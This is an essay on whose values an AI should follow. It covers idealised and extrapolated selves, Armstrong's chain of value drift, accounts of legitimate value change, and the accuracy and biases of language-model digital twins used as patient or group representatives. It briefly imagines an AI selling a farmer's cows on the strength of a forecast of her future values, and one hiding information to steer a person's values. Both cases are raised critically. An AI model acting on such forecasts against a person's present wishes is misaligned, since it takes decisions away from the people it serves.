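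Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see the appeal of the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing them would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

Carlsmith knows he would agree with galaxy Joe if he became him, but he can't tell from this whether galaxy Joe has discovered something valuable or gone badly wrong. He compares this to a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist can predict that she would be glad to have read it and still wonder whether reading it would give her insight or brainwash her. A method of persuasion may be suspect if it could have convinced her of anything. But people grow attached to whichever town they grew up in, and that seems harmless, while some dangerous ideas may persuade only because of their specific content and so would pass this test.

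The choice of world is easier if we ask only who has the right to make it. Galaxy Joe admits that he can't explain the appeal of his world to Carlsmith as he is now, so Carlsmith can't see why galaxy Joe should speak for him. Carlsmith could still decide to trust galaxy Joe, but being told that he is making a mistake doesn't oblige him to.

### Who chooses the procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways of picking out the right idealisation. The first doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, and its most promising candidate is full information. But he asks what an ant or a rock would value if it had full information. Someone deciding whether to put down a dog wouldn't normally consult a vastly more intelligent being that used to be the dog, and it isn't obvious why humans are different. Adding empathy or calm to the procedure would build in value judgements that the facts don't supply.

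The second way is to use the procedure that the person now favours. Yudkowsky does this when he appeals to the people we wish we were. Carlsmith objects that this gives unjustified weight to people's attitudes about procedure and about their own desires. For example, Harriet wants her co-worker to fail but also wants to lose that desire. If we idealise her into the person she wishes she were, the second desire eliminates the first. But both are desires, and Carlsmith asks why the second should take priority just because it is about the first.

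Most people will side with the kinder Harriet, but perhaps only because cruelty is bad. A man might feel sympathy for his neighbours and be ashamed of it because his family taught him to despise softness. The same rule would remove his sympathy and keep his shame. Enoch would ask which desire the man identifies with. That may be a better question than which desire is about the other, but the man may sincerely identify with his family's contempt.

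As with Greenie's choice of a trustee, the attitudes used to choose the procedure are not themselves assessed. But if someone's favourite method of reasoning implies that she should give up a value she cherishes, she can take this as a reason to doubt the method. She may also be torn between several methods, in which case her present attitudes don't determine which one to use.

The third way is to use the procedure she would choose if she were idealised, but this is circular unless we already know how to idealise her. If the resulting self approves of the procedure, that adds as little support here as the improved Fred's approval did. If someone brainwashed Carlsmith into maximising paperclips, he might well look back on the brainwashing as "seeing the light".

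Any fixed stopping point also seems arbitrary. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years and checking one another's reasoning, and he wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. Christiano's definition is precise because it stops at one recording and one environment, but that doesn't show it stops in the right place. Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, or that people should tolerate some vagueness, as they do with the word "bald".

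Carlsmith's last objection to idealizing subjectivism is that it makes people too passive. On this view, you should do whatever you would do with full information. The simulated Marta already has full information, so when she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly her situation. But what she would do is try to do what she should. She could go round this circle forever unless she makes a choice that no further fact about herself can settle. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that idealizing subjectivism should be more like existentialism than its defenders often admit.

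If he is right, this is a serious problem for anyone who uses the simulated Marta to learn about the original. Up to a point, the simulation may be working out what Marta's values imply. But when there is no answer to find and she has to choose, she is making a decision that Marta has not made, and another equally faithful simulation might have chosen differently.

### Advisers of one's own choosing

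Carlsmith concludes that people can choose to treat the outputs of various processes, and the attitudes of various hypothetical selves, "as authoritative to different degrees". A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith replies that the friend can reject that self, because what he would become is just one more fact for him to respond to.

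He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere, has unlimited patience and isn't much cleverer than he is. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. If it built a civilisation of ghosts, he would trust them at first, but less as they became harder to understand.

One reader of the essay commented that he would trust a wiser alter ego over himself as long as its mind stayed within the range that human evolution has produced. This gives a rough boundary for Carlsmith's declining trust, since human judgement developed for dealing with minds of that kind. Another reader objects that nobody chooses among ghosts neutrally, because the chooser's upbringing has already settled which ones appeal to him. Carlsmith answers that he never meant the ghosts to remove such problems, but that taking responsibility for the decision still makes a difference.

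A third reader discusses how much to defer. Some people argue that everyone should bet that different ways of reflecting lead to the same conclusions, because if they don't, all the results are equally good and nothing is lost. The reader replies that this holds only for people whose values are still unsettled, because someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for. Carlsmith finds it plausible that greater confidence favours more cautious idealisation, but adds that very uncertain people might choose caution too.

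Carlsmith's conclusion is persuasive as an account of authority over one's own life. It makes authority depend on something the present person does, and she can do it without understanding everything her adviser knows. The conclusion is harder to apply to a powerful AI. Marta can half trust a friend's advice, but an AI either builds the village's computers or doesn't, so she would have to turn her degrees of trust into definite powers. For instance, she could let the simulated Marta recommend anything, veto a few things and decide almost nothing. Carlsmith's essay is also about what is valuable relative to one person. Preferring the bouncing light to the puppies wouldn't give him the right to impose it on anyone else.

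### Signing in advance

Suppose Marta signs a document before the recording begins, telling the AI to follow whatever her simulated self decides. Unlike Greenie's imaginary choice of a trustee, this is an actual authorisation, and it gives the simulated Marta a standing that the simulation's accuracy alone could not. Marta doesn't know what her simulated self will decide, but people who appoint trustees don't know what their trustees will decide either.

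The signature covers only Marta's own affairs. It can't commit her neighbours, or her sons once they are old enough to decide for themselves, but Christiano's *U* would be the AI's goal for everything it does. She also couldn't foresee the village when she signed. We would expect an ordinary trustee whose marriage created a conflict of interest to disclose it and perhaps step down, but the simulated Marta has nobody outside the simulation to tell before she gives her answer.

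The simulated Marta also remembers signing the document, but she is given three hundred years of work while the original gets the AI's help. If the simulated Marta is a person, the document may authorise her to speak for the original, but it probably can't oblige her to keep working when she wants to stop. Knowing beforehand that she might wake up inside the simulation would make her agreement more informed, but she could still change her mind.

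The signature also should not stop the real Marta from changing her mind. If she reads the answer while of sound mind and rejects it, she can withdraw the authority she gave, as the Russian could ordinarily have released his wife from her promise. An AI that acted before showing her the answer would take that power away. In his comment on *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano recommends giving an AI indirect instructions such as "when the time comes, ask people", but he allows the AI to ask them in a simulation. The simulated person who answered might be married to one of the villagers. If the AI asked the real Marta, she could read the clause about the village and cross it out.

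## A chain of small changes, each approved by the last self

Marta might trust her simulated self, and that self might build a wiser one and trust it in turn, but the last self in the series could still horrify Marta. Stuart Armstrong makes this his main objection to coherent extrapolated volition, in a LessWrong post called *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*. He sees no reason to trust even his own extrapolated volition, because it might develop like this:

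1. Armstrong 1, the actual person, wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 can't see why he should value humans above animals, so he cares equally about every sentient creature.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition, so he extends his concern to all living things.
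5. Armstrong 5 notices that the line between living and non-living things is unclear too, since viruses are hard to place. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be beauty in anything, so he values everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is in turmoil because animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

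Armstrong says only that such drift is possible. He would want his initial values to prevail in any large conflict with later ones. He also doesn't count it in favor of Armstrong 7's values that they developed from his own, since he is fairly sure that torture could make him accept any values.

An imaginary objector points out that nobody tortured Armstrong 7, who is what Armstrong would become by following the path he wants to follow. Armstrong replies that now he knows where the path leads, he must change it. He isn't sure whether to give up becoming more altruistic, altering his own motives, or learning more. All three sound good to him, but he would rather give one up than become Armstrong 7.

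### Where the chain goes wrong

Readers of the post disagreed about which step to forbid. One chose the first, because "more altruism" is too vague an aim to preserve anyone's values. Another chose the last, because there seemed to be reasons for all the others. A third pointed out that Armstrong 5 learns nothing by deciding to value whatever is valuable, and thought that a wiser self should catch the mistake. Unclear boundaries are also a poor reason to treat everything alike, since a rock is clearly not alive even though viruses may be hard to classify.

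These criticisms are fair, but each depends on spotting a particular mistake, and a different chain might contain subtler ones. One reader imagines telling an AI that Armstrong's chain shows what not to do. The AI asks which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The person isn't clever enough to answer and asks to be made a little cleverer, but the AI then asks for a rule that shows which upgrades are safe.

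The early steps also have serious defenders. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025) introduces a review, written with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, of recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. The reviewers think all three accept general principles that invite us to radically lower the priority of human interests, but play this down and suggest fairly conservative measures. If the reviewers are right, careful people can accept a principle while declining to follow it to its conclusions.

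### Approving each step without approving the end

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but approval isn't. You may trust your sister to look after your children, and she may trust her new boyfriend to do it, but that doesn't mean you trust him.

Armstrong 1 might be right to approve of Armstrong 2's values and still be wrong to let Armstrong 2 choose the next self. Armstrong grants that someone you hope to become might act well, but warns that "you can't trust them to want to be the right person". The risk grows each time a new self chooses its successor.

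Here is an invented illustration. Suppose each self keeps 98% of its predecessor's value judgements, and no lost judgement ever returns. After *n* steps, the share of the original's judgements that remains is 0.98ⁿ:

| Steps from the original | Share of the original's judgements kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 35 | 49% |
| 100 | 13% |

Suppose also that everyone in the chain approves of any later self that keeps at least 90% of their own judgements. The original approves of the fifth self, which keeps just over 90%. The fifth approves of the tenth for the same reason. But the tenth keeps only 82% of the original's judgements, so the original doesn't approve of it, even though no single step changed more than 2%.

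Small losses can add up this way, but they don't have to. If people regained some of the judgements they had lost, or only ever changed their minds about food and music, many more of their original judgements would remain. The illustration also counts every judgement equally, but losing the judgement that killing people is wrong may matter more than all the other losses.

### When the distant self is right

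Roy, another invented example, is twenty in Alabama in 1955 and believes that Black and white people should live apart. In the army he shares a tent with a Black soldier, who becomes his friend. Later he works for a Black foreman, and then he votes for candidates his father would have despised. At seventy-five he dotes on grandchildren whose father is Black. A photograph of that family would have disgusted him at twenty. He is rightly glad that he changed.

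Roy may have kept none of his early judgements about race, so a rule that the later self must resemble the original would exclude both him and Armstrong 7. Distance, Yudkowsky's measure of how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to them, doesn't distinguish them either, because both are far from their original selves. Armstrong's post reminded one reader of an eighteenth-century white man who refuses rights to Black people because women might get them next.

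Another reader suggested that an AI should check each change, and all the later changes it would lead to, against the person's present values. This would stop the chain at Armstrong 1. But the same reader saw that profoundly racist people would then never accept a version of themselves without their racism. As a compromise, they proposed that no more than two or three steps should separate a person from their extrapolated self, who could then raise or lower the limit. In the illustration, three steps would preserve 94% of the original's judgements. But if the third self may raise the limit, the chain can continue, so the limit protects the original only if only the original can change it.

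Going by what the person thinks later doesn't separate Roy from Armstrong 7, since Armstrong 7 presumably approves of what he has become too. *future proof ethics* is an attempt to find an approach to ethics whose decisions will look better in hindsight, after a great deal of moral progress. It suggests that some readers may want to make decisions they will later approve of, once they have thought and learned more. This would have been good advice for Roy at twenty.

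We side with the older Roy partly because we share his values. Someone who still believed in segregation would say that Roy's friends had corrupted him. When people's values change, so does their standard for judging the change. Several philosophers therefore look instead at how the change came about.

### Three ways to start caring about cows

Suppose Hanne, a dairy farmer, comes to believe that a cow's suffering matters as much as a person's, which is roughly the view of Armstrong 3. She might reach this belief after a year of arguing with her vegetarian sister and watching what cows do after she takes their calves away. She might instead join a group that deprives her of sleep, cuts her off from her family and showers her with affection whenever she weeps over a cow. Or she might want to be kinder, and take a drug that makes her feel for every animal what she already feels for her dog.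 She ends up with the same values each time, so any difference between the three cases must lie in how she got them.

Nora Ammann argues in a workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, that human values are malleable and can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways. She uses "legitimate" much as political philosophers do when they ask whether a government came to power by a proper procedure, so a change can be legitimate whether or not the new values are good.

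In one of Ammann's examples, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for weeks and comes to love jazz. Elsa comes to love it too, but only because she joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Ammann thinks the key difference is how much each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have gone home at any time, whereas the cult exploited Elsa's psychology to weaken her ability to leave.

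Ammann thinks Finley's case is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. A recommendation algorithm keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz, the algorithm served the company's commercial interests, and such platforms can be addictive. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete account of legitimacy.

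By this criterion, Hanne's year of argument is legitimate because she can stop whenever she likes. What the group did to her isn't, even if she went to the first meeting freely. The drug is legitimate if each tablet wears off overnight, because she can stop the next day. If one tablet works for life, it isn't, because she can't turn back even though she chose to begin. Someone might defend the permanent tablet by comparing it to crossing a rope bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann accepts that her criterion will rule out some good changes, such as a button that would turn everyone against war without letting anyone back out, but she fears that giving it up would risk much worse.

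The criterion doesn't rule out Armstrong 7, though. Each Armstrong chooses the next change freely and could stop, but none of them wants to.

### Whether the changed person would disown the change

John Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* connects autonomy to whether people's values are their own. He thinks a value is a person's own only if they could reflect on it, in light of how they acquired it, without repudiating it. He imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, and who has suppressed the memory. If she would disavow her devotion on learning its cause, her autonomy is in question.

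She would have to reject the devotion itself, not only the way she got it. People can think their parents were too strict and still accept how they turned out. They can pass Christman's test without embracing every trait wholeheartedly, because they fail only if they would feel alienated from a trait, meaning they would want to be rid of it and would resist its effects.

Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes an earlier version of Christman's account. In that version, a desire was autonomous if the person attended to its development as it happened and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if they had attended to it. The lack of resistance couldn't be due to anything that inhibited self-reflection, and the reflection had to be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

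Hanne's year of argument passes both versions. Her time in the group fails the later one if she would reject her new feelings once she understood how the group had produced them. But suppose she leaves, spends ten years among other farmers, learns exactly what the group did, and still can't bear to hear a cow call for its calf. On Christman's later version, the feeling may now be her own. That seems right, because people can make a value their own even if they acquired it badly. But this doesn't excuse the group, or show that Hanne would have accepted this later self as her representative before she joined. Her new values can be fully her own even if she has no right to speak for her earlier self.

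The drug easily passes the earlier version of the test, because Hanne wanted the change. It passes the later version if she wouldn't reject her new feelings when she remembered that they came from a tablet. She is unlikely to reject them, because she took the tablet in order to have them.

Armstrong's chain passes both versions as well. No Armstrong resists the next step, and none would disown his latest value because of how he got it. Christman asks people to reflect on themselves one trait at a time, because nobody can step outside their whole character and inspect it. This is reasonable to ask of human beings, but it is also how Armstrong 7 comes about, because each Armstrong examines one change and nobody compares the last self with the first.

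### Working towards a value you can't yet see

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) wants to explain how people can acquire new values through their own efforts. She adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If your new values follow from your old ones, you have only worked out what you already cared about. If they don't follow, they must have come from chance or outside influence, so the change wasn't your doing.

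Her answer is aspiration. Someone who finds classical music dull may suspect that it has value, and may try to learn to appreciate it by taking classes, copying people who love music, and pretending to enjoy concerts. She knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. Callard's earlier paper *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls the kind of reason such a person acts on "proleptic".

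Callard argues that the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. The student measures her progress by the listener she is trying to become, so the earlier self is "not the lender but the borrower of normative authority". Strawson's dilemma arises, in her view, because people assume the reverse.

Callard uses two ships from philosophy to illustrate how far such a person can change. The crew of Theseus's ship must replace each plank with a matching one so that the ship stays the same. Neurath's boat also never docks, but its sailors can replace a plank with anything they like and slowly turn a rowing boat into a warship. A rule that an extrapolated self must resemble the original treats people as Theseus's ship, but Roy was more like Neurath's boat.

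Hanne aspires if she suspects that she is missing something about cows and tries to see it. Taking the drug is closer to what Callard calls self-cultivation, in which people develop in themselves something they already value, as when someone joins a gym to become a person who likes exercise. Hanne already values kindness, and the drug makes her kinder without teaching her anything about cows.

The group is harder to rule out, because cult members also have mentors, repeat exercises until they get them right and pretend to feel more than they do. In *Philosophy Not Working for You?*, an interview in Miller's Book Review, Callard says that friends can help people aspire but can also lead them into corruption, and that no aspiration is fully authentic. But she holds that helpers assist the aspirant's own work rather than replace it. The group did most of the work of changing Hanne, though she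 might not have noticed this at the time.

Callard gives a reason to doubt Armstrong's chain that the other accounts don't. She points out that people who conclude they ought to value something don't yet value it, and that learning to may take years of work. The Armstrongs skip this work by resetting their values when they notice an inconsistency, so none of them learns what is valuable about a rock. If Armstrong 5 had needed to spend ten years with geologists learning to love rocks as much as people, he might have found less in them than he expected.

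The authority she gives to the later self is also narrower than it sounds. The music student tries to hear what the later listener would hear, and fails if she doesn't, but that doesn't entitle the later listener to cancel the student's holiday to pay for concert tickets.

### Approval that the process produced

All these accounts depend at some point on the judgement of someone who has already begun to change. Hanne can stop taking the tablets, but one of her reasons for taking today's is that she took yesterday's. The cult might have left Elsa unable to feel alienated from her love of jazz. Callard describes people who look back and say they wanted this all along, and Elsa would say the same. Carlsmith raised the same problem with the example of a man brainwashed into maximising paperclips. Asking whether Elsa wants to love jazz doesn't help, because people's desires about their own desires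 may also come from indoctrination, as Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*.

Christman replies that the reflection must not be distorted by anything that guarantees its result. His examples include torture, intimidation, substances that prevent concentration, and an education that leaves people few chances to raise questions. Hanne's approval while she is still in the group therefore doesn't count. Hyun likewise requires that a person's values have a history free of coercion and manipulation. Both conditions stop the regress, because an outsider can find out whether the group kept Hanne awake and doesn't need to ask her if she minded.

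But somebody then has to say what counts as distortion, and people who agree about sleep deprivation may disagree about a strict religious school. A guaranteed result can't be enough to show distortion, since a good proof also guarantees the agreement of everyone who follows it. The difference may be that the proof wouldn't have worked for a false theorem, while the group could have made Hanne weep over bricks. This test excludes crude conditioning but, as Carlsmith noted, not every dangerous idea.

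Ordinary reflection can also distort a person's view of himself. Christman discusses Jude, in Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who is clearly in love with his cousin Sue. When Jude thinks about his feelings, he persuades himself that he cares about her only as a friend. If his friends had waited for his considered view, they would have been wrong about what he felt.

Hanne could also stop the process and reconsider. If she went without the tablets for a month and then wanted them back, it would be hard to say that the drug was causing her approval, although her memory of how it felt might still influence her. This is the best reply for any change that wears off. It doesn't work for a permanent operation, or for the year of argument, because she can't unlearn what her sister told her.

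Before an irreversible change, we could ask a person whether she approves of the method instead of the result. Roy at twenty would have refused to become the man he became, but might not have objected to listening to a soldier who shared his tent. Hanne could agree to argue with her sister and refuse to join any group that wouldn't let her sleep. They would give this approval before the process starts, so the process can't have produced it. But Armstrong 1 also approved of becoming more altruistic and withdrew his approval only when he saw the result, so people need a way to stop as well as a chance to agree beforehand.

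A reader of Armstrong's post proposed that the last self, Armstrong 7, argue his case to the first, Armstrong 1, with neither using any method that the other would call brainwashing if he knew all the facts. The AI would follow the chain only as far as Armstrong 1 could be persuaded. This resembles Ben-Moshe's condition that a patient could accept a judgement by deliberating, and it avoids circularity because the judge is someone the process hasn't changed. Another reader objected that deciding which facts Armstrong 1 needs to know would already settle much of the moral question. The proposer also conceded that a racist might never be convinced. Young Roy could easily hold out against old Roy, who changed his mind through decades of living and working with people he had been taught to avoid, not through an argument.

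### When an AI changes people or predicts that they will change

Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* requires that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Laukkonen and colleagues came close to the first requirement in 2026 by distinguishing guidance that users consent to from goals that somebody else sets for them. By either standard, Hanne may ask an AI system to challenge her views about animals, but a company that wanted to sell her oat milk shouldn't use one to influence her feelings without telling her, even if she was grateful afterwards.

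The second requirement is harder to combine with Armstrong's remedy of changing the path once you see where it leads. If an AI in 1955 had shown Roy a photograph of his future grandchildren, he might have asked for a different tent. He would have been directing his own life, as Ammann thinks people should be able to, but the AI would have helped him avoid a change that was both legitimate and good for him. If the AI had hidden the photograph so that he would grow, it would have been managing his values for him.

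An AI that only extrapolates doesn't change anyone. It might correctly predict that Hanne would come to share her sister's view after a year of honest argument that she could stop at any time. But she hasn't had the argument, so she has had no chance to stop it. Callard says that patients can leave medical knowledge to their doctors because they already know they want a cure, but aspirants can't leave their learning to a mentor in the same way because they don't yet know whether they want the value. If the AI sold Hanne's herd based on its forecast, she would lose her cows while she still thought it was fine to keep them.

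## Software models that answer for a person

The AI that sold Hanne's cows had correctly forecast what she would come to believe. Existing systems mostly have an easier task, answering questions as a particular person would today. Researchers start with a language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then give it information about one person and call the result that person's digital twin. They can test the twin by asking the person the same questions and comparing the answers.

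### How researchers build and score a twin

Suppose Pilar, a retired bus driver, lets researchers make a software twin of her. They could interview her about her life, paste the transcript into a language model's instructions, and ask it to answer a new question as she would. They could do the same with her answers to several hundred survey questions. Both methods leave the model itself unchanged. The researchers could instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for example on Pilar's old emails and posts, until it tends to write what she would write.

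To score the twin, researchers hold back some of Pilar's answers and count how often the twin gives the same ones. But Pilar won't always give the same answer twice either. The researchers therefore ask her again on a second occasion, often two weeks later, and calculate the twin's normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (twin's agreement with Pilar) ÷ (Pilar's agreement with herself)

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, and they also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites a normalised accuracy of 0.85 from the 2024 version. A 2026 revision repeats the test with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, using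 both the interviews and people's other survey answers. The twins matched 72.8% of the answers the researchers had held back, and people matched 79.5% of their own answers two weeks later. The normalised accuracy is therefore 0.728 ÷ 0.795, or about 0.92.

This is further from perfect than it sounds, because someone who knew nothing about Pilar could give the most common answer to every question. That would match 59.3% of people's answers, for a normalised accuracy of 0.75. The twins cover about two-thirds of the distance from that baseline to people's own consistency.

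The score can also exceed 1. Suppose Pilar is torn about a question and says yes 70% of the times she is asked. Her answers on two occasions will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A twin that always says yes will agree with her 70% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 1.21. The twin scores above 1 because it always gives the same answer to a question Pilar is torn about, which isn't obviously desirable in a model that speaks for her.

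### Whether knowing more about a person helps

Park and his colleagues haven't released their interviews, and three of them have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, so tests by other researchers are especially useful. Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several weeks and made the data public. Their digital twins of these participants had a normalised accuracy of 0.88 on questions the researchers had held back. Many of the same researchers then gave the twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation, and compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 measures.

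The results look very different from those of Park and colleagues:

| Test | Twin with a detailed record | Twin with demographics only | Prediction that ignores the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, exact matches | 72.8% | 60.4% | 59.3% |
| 19 new studies, average closeness | 74.8% | 74.6% | 73.4% |

The two rows use different measures. In the new studies, a twin that answers 6 when Pilar answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%, and random answers average 63%. Within the second row, twins given more than 500 of each person's answers were no more accurate, on average, than twins given 14 facts such as age, income and religion.

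The detailed records did help the twins rank people. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given detailed records might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is wrong by one point either way, but the detailed ones show who feels less in control. This could help a researcher, but it doesn't help the two people if the twins are answering for them. Even the ranking was weak, with an average correlation of 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship.

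The first test may have gone better because its questions were closer to the information given to the twins. The interviews answered about half of the questions or gave a basis for inferring an answer. The newer model used in that test could also have helped, although Peng and colleagues got modest results at best with several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Twins also predict what people say better than what they do. Park and colleagues tested their twins on five games with real money at stake, such as deciding how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.29 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. If Pilar's twin had to spend her money, information about her opinions might not help it much.

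### Whose answers come out wrong

Twins tend to err towards the average or a stereotype, which matters more than small, random errors would. In the new studies, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures. They were also closer to the answers of twins given only demographics than to those of the people they were modelling. Newer twins with richer records do better. In the 2026 revision, twins given both interviews and surveys matched the person's answers 73% of the time and those of a model given no information about the person 64% of the time. Their answers still varied less than people's.

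Other recent results are worse. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared US adults' answers to three surveys with those of their twins, which used Claude Opus 4.6. Each twin was given its person's demographics and 71 of their earlier answers, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' percentages were off by an average of 12 points. For example, 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup according to the twins' answers, but the real figure was 43%. If Pilar is Hispanic and has no interest in football, her twin would probably still answer that she was likely to follow the World Cup.

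People with uncommon views fare badly too. In one of the surveys, 11% of adults thought abortion should be illegal in all cases, but the share of twins that gave that answer rounded to zero. Nearly everyone who held this view therefore had a twin that gave a different answer. People were also about four times as likely as the twins to answer "not sure". This is a serious fault in a representative, who ought to be able to report that the person hasn't made up their mind.

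The errors differ between groups. Pew's average error was about 16 points for Republicans and 14 for Democrats, and about 15 for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, adds that twins tend to exaggerate the differences between these groups. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found smaller gaps. For education, income and political ideology, these were no larger than the gaps in how consistently people answered. The unevenness may therefore depend on how researchers build the twins. Until they know when it disappears, the people with the most reason to distrust a twin include those whom other institutions already serve badly.

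Twins' answers can also be biased in favour of the technology twins are made of. In the new studies, their answers were more accepting of hiring algorithms than those of their human counterparts, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. If an employer asked Pilar's twin whether she would mind an algorithm reading her job application, the twin's answer might understate any objection she had, to the employer's benefit.

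### A patient who can no longer correct the model

Two proposed uses go beyond research and would let a model answer for people in decisions that affect them. The first is for patients who can't speak for themselves. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments, notes that most people leave no advance directive and that existing directives often don't cover the decision at hand. Relatives who have to guess what the patient would want are often wrong, and many find the responsibility distressing.

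In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model called a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and use facts such as a patient's age, sex and religion to estimate what she would choose. Critics objected that doctors should follow the patient's own values rather than statistics about people like her. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) with a personalised version, a language model that learns from material such as the patient's own writing and social media posts.

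Suppose Pilar has a stroke, and her sister must decide whether doctors should insert a feeding tube. The personalised predictor gives a 90% chance that Pilar would refuse it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates two parts of substituted judgment: the factual question of what she would have decided in these circumstances, and the moral claim that her doctors ought to act on the answer. The predictor's accuracy bears only on the factual question, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that a model should decide instead of her sister.

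Defenders have an argument for the moral claim. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* presents substituted judgment as a way to respect the autonomy that patients used to have. It adds that often no option is medically best, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. This is a good reason for Pilar's sister to consult the predictor, since it may reveal things about Pilar's values that she doesn't know. But the prediction is then evidence for a decision that somebody else still has to make.

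The predictor's accuracy is also hard to establish, because researchers can test it only on people who can still answer, as with human surrogates. Pilar's posts may mislead it, because people write posts for an audience. Digital twins already do worse on questions where people care how their answers will look.

While she was well, Pilar could have agreed that her sister should consult the predictor, or even that its answer should settle certain decisions. That would have been an actual authorisation, like the document Marta signed. The participants in Park and colleagues' study agreed only to academic use of their data, so even the best of those twins has no permission to make decisions for anyone.

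Pilar could also have inspected the predictor. If she had asked it about feeding tubes, it might have answered that she would refuse one because she once joked online that she would rather die than eat hospital food, and she could have corrected that. But if she had read its answer, thought about it and approved it, her sister would now be following Pilar's own decision, and the predictor would only have helped Pilar write a directive. The title *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes this change well. The predictions would still matter in situations Pilar never considered, but nobody would have checked them.

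The right to withdraw is the hardest protection to preserve, because Pilar can cancel the arrangement only until the stroke. After that, her sister would need the power to overrule the predictor for her, especially if the company behind it had replaced the model since Pilar tested it. Pew Research Center found that GPT-5.1 made the American public look more extreme than it is, while Claude Opus 4.6 made it look more moderate. If a software update could change the answer about the feeding tube, Pilar's consent to one version is weak support for relying on the next.

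Some critics reject even the personalised predictor. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* proposes a different use of AI to predict patients' preferences. Any such replacement would raise the same question of who had authorised it.

### A stand-in at the discussion table

The second use is in group decisions, where the person may be able to speak but absent. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies groups of three to five people who discuss a question such as whether to tax wealth. Each person writes an opinion, and an AI mediator drafts a statement that they might all accept. Each person then critiques the draft, and the mediator revises it. The researchers trained models to write the critiques in people's place.

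They first needed a standard for when a model may count as someone's representative. They reject the obvious one, that the model should write exactly what the person would have written. It is too strict because it would require the model to copy Pilar's spelling, which makes no difference to the outcome. It is also too lax, because small errors that look harmless in one message may grow as a discussion continues.

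They look at outcomes instead. Let ω be the group's final statement when Pilar takes part, and ω′ the final statement when a model replaces her. Each member of the group gets a payoff *g* from a statement, which here means how strongly they agree with it. The model represents Pilar perfectly if, for every decision procedure under consideration,

E[*g*(ω)] = E[*g*(ω′)]

for each member, where E is the average over all the ways the discussion might go. If the two sides differ, the largest gap under any of the procedures measures how badly the model represents her.

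Jarrett and colleagues used records from 2,290 people in the UK. They fine-tuned models on some participants' critiques, then had the models write critiques for other participants based on each person's original opinion. Replacing one person or the whole group with these models barely changed the payoffs. However, another AI model estimated those payoffs, and no participants judged the new statements. The researchers acknowledge that people's own endorsement is the strongest test of a representative.

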